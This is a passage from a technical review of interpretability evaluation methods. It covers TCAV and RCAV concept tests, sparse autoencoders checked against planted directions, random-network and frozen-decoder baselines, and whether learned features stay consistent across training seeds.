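Given two images, RCAV correctly identified the more sensitive one in 92% of pairs. TCAV's slope did so in 45%, no better than guessing. On a second dataset, photographs of clothes with planted textures, RCAV was correct in 64% of pairs and TCAV's slope in 53%.

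The result shows that the slope is a poor guide to which predictions depend on a concept, even when the concept vector comes from labelled examples. It doesn't refute the TCAV score, which Kim and colleagues designed to describe a class rather than a single image, because a slope can have the right sign in every image and still rank the images badly.

### Directions planted in activations

A planted shape or contrast level still has to pass through a network, which may represent it in an unexpected way. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, removed that uncertainty by generating the activations themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions of length 1 in a 100-dimensional space and built each artificial activation as

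x = Σᵢ bᵢ cᵢ fᵢ

Here fᵢ is the i-th planted direction, bᵢ is 1 if that concept is active and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is its strength, usually close to 1. About 20 of the 3,200 concepts were active at a time. In one dataset, every concept had the same probability of being active, 0.00625. In the other, the probabilities had a long tail, as they do in practice. The most common concepts were active in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000.

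Korznikov and colleagues trained four designs of sparse autoencoder on these data: TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. Unlike TopK, BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a whole batch of inputs, so one input can use more of them than another. Matryoshka arranges its latents in a hierarchy. Every autoencoder had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so its settings matched the truth exactly. Korznikov and colleagues then measured reconstruction and recovery separately:

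explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

recovery of fᵢ = the largest cosine between fᵢ and any decoder column

Explained variance is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for an autoencoder that always outputs the average activation. Recovery is 1 if the dictionary contains the planted direction exactly.

With equal frequencies, TopK recovered 99.9% of the planted directions. The other three designs recovered almost none, although their explained variance was about 0.67. In BatchTopK's dictionary, only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a match with a cosine above 0.8. With long-tailed frequencies, explained variance was about 0.71 for all four designs, even though TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others between 7% and 9%, a roughly fivefold difference.

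#### How reconstruction can succeed without recovery

In the long-tailed data, the autoencoders recovered mainly the most frequent directions and missed the rare ones, partly because common concepts dominate the reconstruction error. The most common 8% of the planted concepts account for just over half of all activity, and the most common 43% for about 99%, so an autoencoder can ignore most of the rare concepts with very little increase in error.

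This can't explain the failure with equal frequencies, where every concept contributes the same amount. In that case, the dictionary is large enough to rebuild activations from the wrong directions. Among 3,200 random directions unrelated to the planted ones, the closest to a given activation typically has a cosine of about 0.34 with it, and so accounts for about 12% of its squared length. A second direction can then account for part of what remains, and so on. Twenty directions chosen this way can rebuild most of the activation, even though none of them is a planted concept. The next activation gets a different set of twenty. The training objective measures only how well the directions rebuild the activation together, so it doesn't detect that the individual directions are wrong.

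TopK recovered the planted directions almost perfectly, so the other designs did not fail for lack of information in the data. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active features for each input leaves the optimiser fewer alternative descriptions to settle on.

They also argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, because their planted concepts are independent of one another while real ones are correlated. On SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with correlated planted concepts, TopK again recovered the most. But their artificial data are harder than real activations in one respect. The data have 32 concepts per dimension, the same as the ratio of latents to dimensions in many real autoencoders, but only 100 dimensions. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a direction's nearest neighbour has a cosine of about 0.34 with it. Among 73,728 random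 directions in 2,304 dimensions, also 32 per dimension, the cosine is about 0.09, so a real layer could keep its concepts much further apart.

Autoencoders recover planted directions better when the data are less crowded. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, planted 512 directions in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. With a suitable sparsity penalty and enough latents, autoencoders recovered these directions almost perfectly. Planted data can therefore show that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee recovery, but the recovery rate in an artificial dataset is not an estimate of the rate in a language model.

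### Random example sets

The t-test that Kim and colleagues built into TCAV is also a random control, and compares a concept's scores with the fixed value 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a variant in which analysts also train vectors to separate one random set from another, then use a t-test to compare the average TCAV score of these random vectors with the concept's average. The random average is often very close to 0.5, but analysts measure it instead of assuming it. According to *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023), ACE tests its clusters in the same way.

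This control is limited because it uses a t-test, which compares averages and can detect tiny differences given enough runs. Suppose a concept's score averages 0.52 over 500 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard error is 0.05/√500, or about 0.002, so the average is roughly nine standard errors above 0.5 and the concept passes easily. But single random vectors may well score anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, and a score of 0.52 would not be unusual among them.

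A concept can also get consistent scores simply because its examples have similar activations. Every run then produces nearly the same vector, and so nearly the same score, which is rarely exactly 0.5. This is especially likely with ACE's clusters, because k-means groups segments by the similarity of their activations.

Pfau and colleagues replaced the t-test with a permutation test. They shuffle the labels that mark which images show the concept, train a new vector on the shuffled labels and compute its score. They repeat this 500 times, and the p-value is the fraction of shuffled vectors whose scores are at least as far from the neutral value of 0.5 as the concept's score. If 300 of the 500 were at least as far from 0.5 as the concept with a score of 0.52, that concept would have a p-value of 0.6 and fail the test.

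Pfau and colleagues compared TCAV with its t-test and RCAV with the permutation test on concepts that should not matter for a class, namely colours for "apron" and textures for "great white shark". With TCAV, all of these concepts came out as significant, even after correction for the number of tests. RCAV had a false positive rate of 5% for the colours and 13% for the textures before correction, and 0% for both afterwards. Pfau and colleagues attribute TCAV's result to the t-test, which underestimates how widely the scores of random vectors vary.

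Some of the difference in this comparison may come from RCAV taking a full step instead of using the slope, rather than from the permutation test. The right answer here is also only an intuition, since a classifier might well use skin texture to recognise a shark. Some of the positives could therefore be correct, although it is hard to believe that all of them were. A test that rejected every concept would also have no false positives, so we would need to know how often the permutation test misses a concept that matters.

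Finding out whether a concept direction exists because of training requires comparing the network with an untrained one. Random example sets can show only whether the direction stands out from others in the same network. Better statistics would not remove this limit. *α-TCAV* (2026), for example, traces the randomness in TCAV scores to the sample of class images and the concept vector, and treats the network as fixed.

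### Networks with random weights

Heap and colleagues made this comparison with Pythia, a family of language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of each trained model and of three random versions:

- a model with every weight redrawn at random, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights;
- a model with redrawn weights that kept the learned embeddings, the vectors that represent each token (a word or piece of a word) at the model's input, and the matching weights at its output;
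- the original model as it was before training began.

They also ran the trained models on noise by giving each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

For 100 latents from each autoencoder, the researchers computed an automated interpretation score, which measures how well a language model can use a latent's label to predict where the latent is active. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell nearly to the level of guessing only with the noise inputs. On most measures of reconstruction, the trained and random models were also much closer to each other than to the noise control.

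Some other comparisons do separate trained from random networks. In the smallest Pythia model, the random versions had relatively low interpretation scores. Heap and colleagues note that Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* had found a clear difference for a one-layer model. They also cite chess research in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. So the score does not always fail, but it did in the largest language model they tested, where researchers would most like to rely on it.

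#### What there is to interpret in a random network

One latent from a fully random model was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", which have nothing in common except that token. A random network still gives similar activations to repeated occurrences of the same token, so an autoencoder can find a latent for it. A label that mentions the token can then predict where the latent is active.

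The mathematics of a single layer shows why random weights need not destroy this structure. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse sum of vectors, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the vectors and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The result is a sum of new vectors, the columns of WD, with the same sparse coefficients z. An autoencoder could find this structure even though W is untrained. Real networks also contain non-linear steps, and in toy experiments by Heap and colleagues, random networks sometimes made data look even sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving or creating sparsity matters more in language models.

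To find a difference that the interpretation score misses, they measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. If p_t is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token t, its entropy is

H = −Σ_t p_t log p_t

A latent that is active only on "small" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of log₂ 8, or 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, entropy tended to be lower, and the latents did not become more complex in later layers.

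The noise inputs also produced high entropy, so entropy alone does not measure quality. It is more informative when combined with the interpretation score. In the random models, latents with higher entropy tended to have worse labels. The trained model also had latents that were active on many different tokens but whose labels still predicted their activity well. This group is not visible in an average over all latents.

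Heap and colleagues show that a high average score can come from the text and the architecture alone. They do not claim that autoencoders fail to capture what trained models have learned. Their results also do not show that autoencoders invent structure, because a "Stark" latent correctly describes a random network's activations. This control cannot test whether a network uses a concept, because a random language model predicts text so badly that it has no meaningful behaviour to preserve or edit.

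### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. Their main experiments use layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, whose activations have 2,304 numbers, and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. They compared fully trained autoencoders with three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, the concept vectors keep their random starting values, while the encoder learns which of them to use for each activation.
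- In the soft-frozen decoder, the concept vectors can move during training, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.
- In the frozen encoder, the directions that determine where each latent is active stay random, while the thresholds and the concept vectors are free to learn.

The abstract summarises the comparison in three pairs of scores, with the baseline first: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. These pairs do not all describe the same baseline. The interpretability and editing figures belong to the soft-frozen decoder, although the paper's results section gives its interpretability as 0.88. The probing figure belongs to the frozen decoder. The full results for BatchTopK, averaged over three runs with about 160 active latents per input, look less uniform:

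| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained autoencoder in every column. Across all the models, layers and designs compared, the trained version was significantly better in all 30 tests of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs each, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that the two are equal. Still, many of the gaps are small, and they should have been large if only meaningful concepts could score well on these metrics.

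#### Which baseline tests which score

Probing trains a classifier on the one latent whose average activity differs most between texts with and without a given property, such as positive sentiment. Guessing would score 0.50, and the frozen decoder's improvement on that is almost nine tenths of the trained autoencoder's. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with the property by chance.

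But the probing and interpretation scores depend only on where the latents are active, which the encoder determines. Both frozen-decoder baselines still train the encoder, so the frozen encoder is the stricter control for these two scores, and it shows a clearer difference from full training. The probing score falls from 0.72 with full training to 0.64 with a frozen encoder. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents have an interpretation score above 0.7, while the fully trained autoencoder averages 0.90.

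For the figures in the table, Korznikov and colleagues drew the frozen decoder's starting vectors from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so the vectors tend to point in directions in which the language model's activations vary. With directions drawn uniformly instead, explained variance was 0.43 rather than 0.57.

The editing score is RAVEL's Disentangle score, on which an edit with no effect gets about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore close to failure, and RAVEL does distinguish it from the trained autoencoder's 0.72. In layer 19 of the same model, however, the trained BatchTopK autoencoder scores only 0.51, and in a layer of Llama-3-8B it scores 0.53. The baselines come close to the trained autoencoder in those two layers mainly because it does little better than an edit with no effect.

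#### How random the soft-frozen decoder is

The soft-frozen decoder is the closest match in interpretability and editing, but it also learns the most of any baseline. Korznikov and colleagues chose it because they had seen concept vectors stay near their starting values early in training. After 5% of the training steps, one autoencoder had an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, although most of its vectors had barely turned. The researchers suspect that autoencoders achieve much of their performance by making small adjustments to random directions, but they don't claim to have confirmed this.

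A calculation supports this choice. The probability that any of the 73,728 random starting vectors has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a given concept is below 10⁻³¹⁵, so close alignment is practically impossible.

Partial alignment is another matter. A cosine of 0.8 allows a vector to turn by about 37 degrees. If w₀ is the starting vector and u is a concept's direction at right angles to it, then

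w = 0.8w₀ + 0.6u

has length 1 and satisfies the constraint. Its cosine with the concept is 0.6. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the soft-frozen decoder can learn to point much more towards a concept than chance would allow.

When Korznikov and colleagues raised the required cosine from 0.8 to 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68. With uniformly drawn directions that could not move at all, it was 0.56. Even at 0.95, a vector can reach a cosine of 0.31 with a concept. The larger drop came when the vectors could not learn, which suggests that a small learned component contributes much to the score. The soft-frozen decoder's success in editing is therefore poor evidence that random directions are as good as learned ones.

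#### What follows from a matched score

The strength of a score as evidence depends on how much more likely an autoencoder is to get it if it has learned meaningful concepts than if it has not. If a baseline without such concepts gets the same score, the two probabilities are about equal and the score is little evidence either way. A match therefore shows that the metric can't establish whether an autoencoder has learned meaningful concepts, but not that the trained autoencoder has none. Korznikov and colleagues make the same distinction and present their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods rather than a judgment of sparse autoencoders.

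Korznikov and colleagues probed with five latents instead of one to test a possible defence of autoencoders, that several latents may represent a concept together even if no single latent does. For BatchTopK in layer 12, the trained autoencoder scored 0.85 and the best baseline 0.80, a somewhat wider gap than with one latent. They consider the advantage too small to support the defence. They add that researchers usually label and edit latents one at a time, which makes sense only if single latents are meaningful.

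They also compared trained and random autoencoders on CLIP, a model that processes images and text, by looking at the images that activated each latent. Some trained latents in two of the four layers showed clearer concepts than the random ones, but many in the other two remained ambiguous. They judged this by eye, without scores, so the comparison gives little evidence of how often the difference appears.

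The tests with planted directions and frozen baselines seem to give conflicting results for TopK. It recovered nearly all the planted directions when they were equally common, yet on Gemma's activations its frozen versions scored about as well as the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage was an artefact of the simplified data, but their own argument doesn't support so strong a conclusion. If these metrics cannot detect whether an autoencoder has found the right directions, then similar scores for the trained and frozen versions don't show whether the trained version found them.

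## Consistency across random seeds

Most discovery methods start from random values. K-means usually starts from random cluster centres, and a sparse autoencoder starts from random weights. The random seed is the number that fixes these starting values. A method is consistent across seeds if separate runs, on the same activations and with the same settings, find the same concepts. Researchers can check this on any network, because they don't need to know the correct concepts in advance. The network is the same in every run, so any difference in the concepts found comes from the method.

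### Matching the concepts of two runs

The order of the latents in a dictionary has no meaning. As Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out, an autoencoder with shuffled latents still computes the same function and contains the same concepts. Comparing two runs therefore requires matching, which pairs their concepts by similarity, usually the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Call the concept vectors of one run a₁, …, aₖ and those of the other b₁, …, bₖ. Researchers use four main measures:

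- Best-match cosine: the highest cosine that aᵢ has with any vector of the other run, maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, bⱼ). Several vectors may have the same best match.
- One-to-one matching: every aᵢ gets a different partner. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing π with the highest average cosine, (1/k) Σᵢ cos(aᵢ, b_π(i)).
- Share above a threshold: the fraction of vectors whose partner has a cosine of at least θ. The usual θ is 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees.
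- Reappearance probability: the fraction of other runs in which aᵢ has a best-match cosine of at least θ.

Suppose two runs return three vectors each, with these cosines between them:

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| a₂ | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| a₃ | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.72 |

Best-match pairs both a₁ and a₂ with b₁, and a₃ with b₃. All three cosines exceed 0.7, so the share is three out of three. One-to-one matching can use b₁ only once. The highest total cosine is 0.95 + 0.30 + 0.72 = 1.97, which pairs a₂ with b₂ at a cosine of 0.30, so the share falls to two out of three. The first run has two similar vectors where the second has one, and b₂ has no close counterpart in the first run. Best-match would also have shown that b₂ lacks a counterpart if we had started from the second run, because the highest cosine of b₂ is only 0.30.

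With real dictionaries, the choice of matching rule usually matters little. Paulo and Belrose got essentially the same share with either rule. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found a 98% overlap between the latents matched under the two rules.

A stricter rule makes a much bigger difference. Paulo and Belrose match latents twice, once by their encoder directions and once by their decoder directions (the concept vectors). They count a latent as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

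### How many concepts recur

Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders, each with about 33,000 latents, on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order. When matched across the two runs, the latents fell into two groups: those with a close counterpart and "orphans" whose partner was barely related to them. By the strict rule, the runs shared 42% of their latents. For an autoencoder with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, the share was about 30%.

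They then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia. About 35% of the latents in a given dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of recurring in each new run, only about 1% would have remained unmatched after eight comparisons. Some latents therefore recur much more reliably than others, a difference that can't be seen from the average share alone.

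In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues match concept vectors one-to-one across four runs and report the average cosine. On DINOv2, a large image model, it was 0.54 for TopK autoencoders and 0.71 for autoencoders with the older activity penalty. They interpret a value near 0.5 to mean that roughly half the concepts return and the other half are new. But the average would also be 0.54 if every vector had turned by 57 degrees, and then no concept would pass a threshold of 0.7.

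Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same average in *Position*, but ignored the sign of each cosine. They got 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on a language model and concluded that the right design can achieve high consistency.

Gerasimov and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2, an older language model. The runs processed the same tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. They then looked for each latent from one run in the other 95. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

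| Study | Network | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | Share of latents that pass the strict rule | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | Share of latents that pass the strict rule | 42% |
| Fel and colleagues | DINOv2 | Average cosine, one-to-one | 0.54 |
| Song and colleagues | A language model | Average cosine without sign, one-to-one | 0.80 |
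| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | Average reappearance probability, decoder only | 0.75 |

These figures can't be ranked against each other. A mean reappearance probability of 0.75 means that a second run contains a match for 75% of the latents on average, so it is a share, like Paulo and Belrose's figure. But Gerasimov and colleagues didn't require the encoder directions to agree, and they used a different model and a smaller dictionary. An average cosine can't be converted into a share.

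The choice of matching rule alone can greatly change the result. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, applied two rules to the same autoencoders, trained on images of handwritten digits. They found that 48% of the latents had a counterpart in another run under best-match on the decoder, but fewer than 2% did under the strict rule.

### Why runs disagree

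Suppose a group of activations is spread evenly over a plane. One training run might describe them with the axes e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1), and another with axes turned by 45 degrees, f₁ = (0.707, 0.707) and f₂ = (−0.707, 0.707). The point (3, 1) can be written as 3e₁ + e₂ or as 2.83f₁ − 1.41f₂. Both pairs rebuild every point in the plane exactly, so they can't be told apart by reconstruction error. Sparse autoencoders don't allow negative activations, but they can include the opposite of each axis as an extra latent. Every point then needs at most two active latents with either pair.

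When two perpendicular pairs of axes lie in the same plane, each axis in one pair is at most 45 degrees from an axis in the other. The cosine of 45 degrees is about 0.707, so a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 counts every axis as having recurred.

If the activations are not spread evenly, sparsity can determine which axes a dictionary uses. Suppose they all lie along e₁ or e₂. The activation (1, 0) then needs one latent with a value of 1 in the first dictionary, and two latents with a value of 0.707 each in the second. A penalty on total activity is 1 in the first case and 1.41 in the second, so it favours the first dictionary. A TopK autoencoder that may use two latents per input can rebuild the activation perfectly with either dictionary, so its reconstruction loss is the same for both.

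This may partly explain why autoencoders with an activity penalty are more stable across seeds than TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose found this difference even at equal sparsity, and Gerasimov and colleagues found the same on GPT-2. In the latter's TopK autoencoders, the share of unstable latents grew with the number of latents allowed to be active per input.

| Autoencoder | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
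|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with activity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with activity penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |

Gerasimov and colleagues describe a trade-off between stability and reconstruction at comparable sparsity. But poor reconstruction alone can't account for the ReLU autoencoder's stability, because with 91 active latents it explains almost the same variance as the TopK autoencoder with 32, and it is still clearly more stable. Longer training reduced TopK's share of unstable latents until it levelled off at about 8%.

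#### When the answer is unique

*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a known mathematical condition under which a sparse description is unique. The condition depends on the spark of a dictionary, which is the smallest number of its vectors that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2m, no activation has two different descriptions that each use at most m vectors. Any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so a dictionary with three latents in one plane has a spark of at most 3 and can meet the condition only for m = 1.

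For the dictionary itself to be unique, the data must also be rich enough. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem for dictionaries of K vectors with k active at a time. It guarantees that a set of

k × C(K, k)²

activations exists, where C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k vectors out of K, such that any two dictionaries that meet the spark condition and rebuild the whole set perfectly are identical apart from order and scale. For the GPT-2 autoencoders, with K = 16,384 and k = 64, that is more than 10³⁶⁰ activations. Smaller sets may be enough, but the theorem doesn't promise it, and real autoencoders never reconstruct perfectly. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries that autoencoders learn meet conditions of this kind.

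Song and colleagues also tested the idea on artificial data with 16 planted directions in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time. TopK autoencoders recovered the directions with an average cosine of 0.97, and ReLU autoencoders with 0.63. A random direction in eight dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.68, ignoring sign, with the closest of 16 others, so 0.63 may be no better than chance. Runs agreed more when recovery was better, which supports using consistency as a substitute for measuring recovery when the true directions are unknown.

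TopK did better here, but on real activations Paulo and Belrose, and also Gerasimov and colleagues, found the reverse. One likely reason is that k matched the true number of active directions, as it did in Korznikov and colleagues' test, so no latents were left over for alternative descriptions. In a real network this number is unknown and probably varies from input to input.

Even where one dictionary is best, training may not reach it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the training objective's many local optima, which are solutions that no small adjustment can improve. Different starting weights can lead to different optima.

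### What the unstable latents are

Gerasimov and colleagues compared stable and unstable latents by removing samples of each from the autoencoder's reconstruction. They removed four times as many unstable latents because these are active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing the unstable latents still reduced explained variance only slightly, while removing the stable ones reduced it substantially. When the reduced reconstruction replaced GPT-2's own activation, the model's predictions also worsened much more without the stable latents. The stable latents therefore carry most of the information needed for GPT-2's predictions, and their higher frequency does not explain the difference.

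Stable and unstable latents also differ in their labels, which were written by a language model. Labels for unstable latents mostly describe spelling, such as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words". Labels for stable latents more often describe phrases, grammatical roles or topics, such as "no longer" and related negations. Among labels that predicted activity reasonably well, the word "substring" appeared in 39% for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%. In 88 of 100 cases, GPT-5 could tell from the label alone whether a latent was stable.

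Individual unstable latents do not recur across runs, but together they occupy a similar part of activation space in every run. The main directions that summarise one run's unstable vectors also summarise those of other runs well. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise unstable vectors in one run, and it did almost as well on other runs. They conclude that different runs often learn different axes within the same subspace, as in the example of the plane.

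They tested whether this mechanism is sufficient by building artificial activations from 100 planted directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the directions could point anywhere in the space, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. The autoencoders found the 80 in nearly every run. The latents for the other 20 had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, although the plane they covered was similar from run to run.

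In GPT-2 the shared subspace is far larger than a plane. Its effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions the vectors fill, is about 60% to 65% of the 768 available, compared with 80% for the stable latents. Knowing that a latent lies in a subspace of more than 450 dimensions reveals little about what it represents. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that their results do not prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

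### Whether matched concepts have the same effect

Two latents can point the same way and still be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore tests whether removing a latent changes a network's output in the same way as removing its match from another run. If δ is the change in output from the first removal and δ′ the change from the second, the error is

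ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

summed over a set of images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. For example, a second change with the right direction but half the size just passes.

Li trained five autoencoders in each of three settings on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and tested 2,560 matched pairs per setting. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the setting. No pair passed when the second autoencoder had random concept vectors or when Li shuffled the matches, so not just any two latents would pass.

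A similar calculation at the layer where the latents act shows how lenient a threshold of 0.7 is. There the error equals

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the two concept vectors, ρ is the cosine between the latents' activity patterns, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Even with identical activity patterns (ρ = 1), the smallest possible error is 1 − c². For c = 0.7 this is 0.51, about twice the limit. The axes in the plane, with c = 0.707, would fail as well. This layer error predicted the result at the output incorrectly for at most 1.3% of pairs, although Li added it only after seeing the main results. A separate rule that Li fitted to the cosines alone required 0.96 for the concept vectors.

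A researcher's conclusion may be reproducible even if the individual latents are not. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, studied small networks that solve physical equations, such as the heat equation. For each network, they trained three autoencoders with 512 latents. By cosine similarity, the three dictionaries had little in common. After one-to-one matching, the average cosine was only about 0.35, and 1% to 2% of the latents had a match above 0.7. For comparison, the networks' activations have 128 dimensions, and the closest of 512 random directions in that space would already have a cosine of about 0.27 with a given latent.

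Patil and colleagues nevertheless report a stable causal finding. For each physical quantity, such as the steepness of the solution, they removed the latent whose activity followed it most closely. They measured the smallest part of the space-time grid that contained 80% of the resulting change in output. This part averaged 32% of the grid, compared with 59% for principal components, so the latents' effects were more concentrated.

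The evidence for stability is weaker than the claim. Patil and colleagues assess stability across differently initialised networks, not across autoencoders trained on the same network. They also state that the standard deviation was below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but their results table gives spreads between 0.11 and 0.33. Those spreads may include differences between physical quantities, but they do not establish stability. Such a finding could still hold after a change of dictionary, since a search through 512 latents may find a suitable one in every run.

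### Whether an unstable concept is unreal

Song and colleagues argue that consistency should be a standard requirement for autoencoders. Labelling latents takes a lot of work, and if the latents change between runs, researchers have to repeat it each time. When the training data are private, outsiders cannot check a latent against them, so its recurrence in other runs is one of the few signs that it is not an accident. Inconsistency also lets someone train several dictionaries and pick the one that happens to contain a hoped-for concept.

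But a concept that is missing from a second dictionary may still be in the network. One of Paulo and Belrose's orphans was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given only the orphan's label could tell with 87% accuracy which texts activated it, yet the cosine similarity between the orphan and its partner in the other run was just 0.10. Because a dictionary has a limited number of entries, each run may include only some of the useful patterns. Rare patterns are the most likely to be missing, as in the test with planted directions.

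The orphan's good label does not show that the network uses this pattern, because Heap and colleagues found similarly good labels in random networks. The removal experiments on GPT-2 suggest that the unstable latents matter little on average, but a few of them could still matter.

Instability is most damaging to the claim that a concept is a natural unit. If a network uses a plane, every axis in it can be decoded, and removing any of them may change the output. But if the network has no preferred axes there, a researcher who labels one axis as a unit of the computation is describing an artifact of the autoencoder, although the plane itself can still be real. Paulo and Belrose similarly regard whole dictionaries as "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

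### Agreement that comes from the method

A concept can recur across runs because every run has the same bias. PCA is the extreme case because its solution is normally unique, so it returns the same vectors every time for a given set of activations, apart from their signs. Yet in the test with planted shapes, its concepts missed about one of the five relevant shapes on average.

Runs may also agree because they share a random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 language models, began from the same seed. Matches between these autoencoders may therefore overstate how well runs with different seeds would agree.

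The same question arises for the method that Fel and colleagues designed to make autoencoders stable. An ordinary autoencoder can place a concept vector anywhere, even in a direction where the network has no activations. An archetypal autoencoder anchors each vector to the data by making it a weighted average of real activations. To keep the calculation manageable, Fel and colleagues first reduce the activations to 32,000 k-means centres and then compute the dictionary as

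D = WC + Λ

Each row of C is a centre, and each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to 1. Λ is a small, bounded correction that lets vectors lie slightly outside the range of the averages. On DINOv2, this raised the average matched cosine from 0.54 to 0.93, while the explained variance hardly changed (from 89.5% to 89.3%).

In the published pseudocode, however, W starts as the identity matrix and Λ as zero, so every concept vector begins at one of the centres. If all runs use the same centres, they begin with the same dictionary, whatever the seed. Li reports that Brzozowski and Chung traced the stability of archetypal autoencoders to their initialisation and to the metric used to measure it. The metric could matter because archetypal vectors are more crowded, and crowded vectors tend to have higher cosines with one another even when they represent different things. The stable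 rank of the archetypal dictionary, which is roughly the number of directions that dominate it, is 5.9, compared with 141.6 for TopK.

Other evidence suggests that anchoring does more than make the runs look alike. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects each, passed them through image models and checked whether any single latent indicated that each object was present. With DINOv2, the archetypal autoencoder reached an average accuracy of 0.94, against 0.81 for TopK. Ordinary autoencoders do not agree automatically either, since the stable share collapsed when Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on an untrained GPT-2. The same group could not get competitive reconstructions from archetypal autoencoders on text, so anchoring may not suit every network.

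### Other ways to make runs agree

Jedryszek and Crook add a penalty on the squared size of the autoencoder's weights, which favours solutions with small weights among those that fit equally well. On Pythia-70M, this raised the share of latents that passed the strict rule from under 2% to about 35%. These percentages count only live latents, and the penalty had eliminated most of the dictionary, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 latents in one setting. The number of shared latents therefore rose much less than the percentages suggest, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary autoencoder with about 1,500 latents would learn similar concepts, but did not test this.

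They also report that adding a latent's concept vector to the model's activations changed the generated text in the expected way in 13.0% of attempts, up from 6.3%. This comparison excludes 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the regularised autoencoder because the labelling step gave them no valid label. Counting them as failures would lower the success rate to 8.0%.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several runs rather than changing the training objective. They removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 latents with the highest reappearance probability and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. A modest number of runs was enough to fill the dictionary mostly with stable latents. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary TopK autoencoder. Its average interpretation score was slightly higher (0.85 versus 0.82), but its scores on two tests of targeted edits were slightly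 lower.

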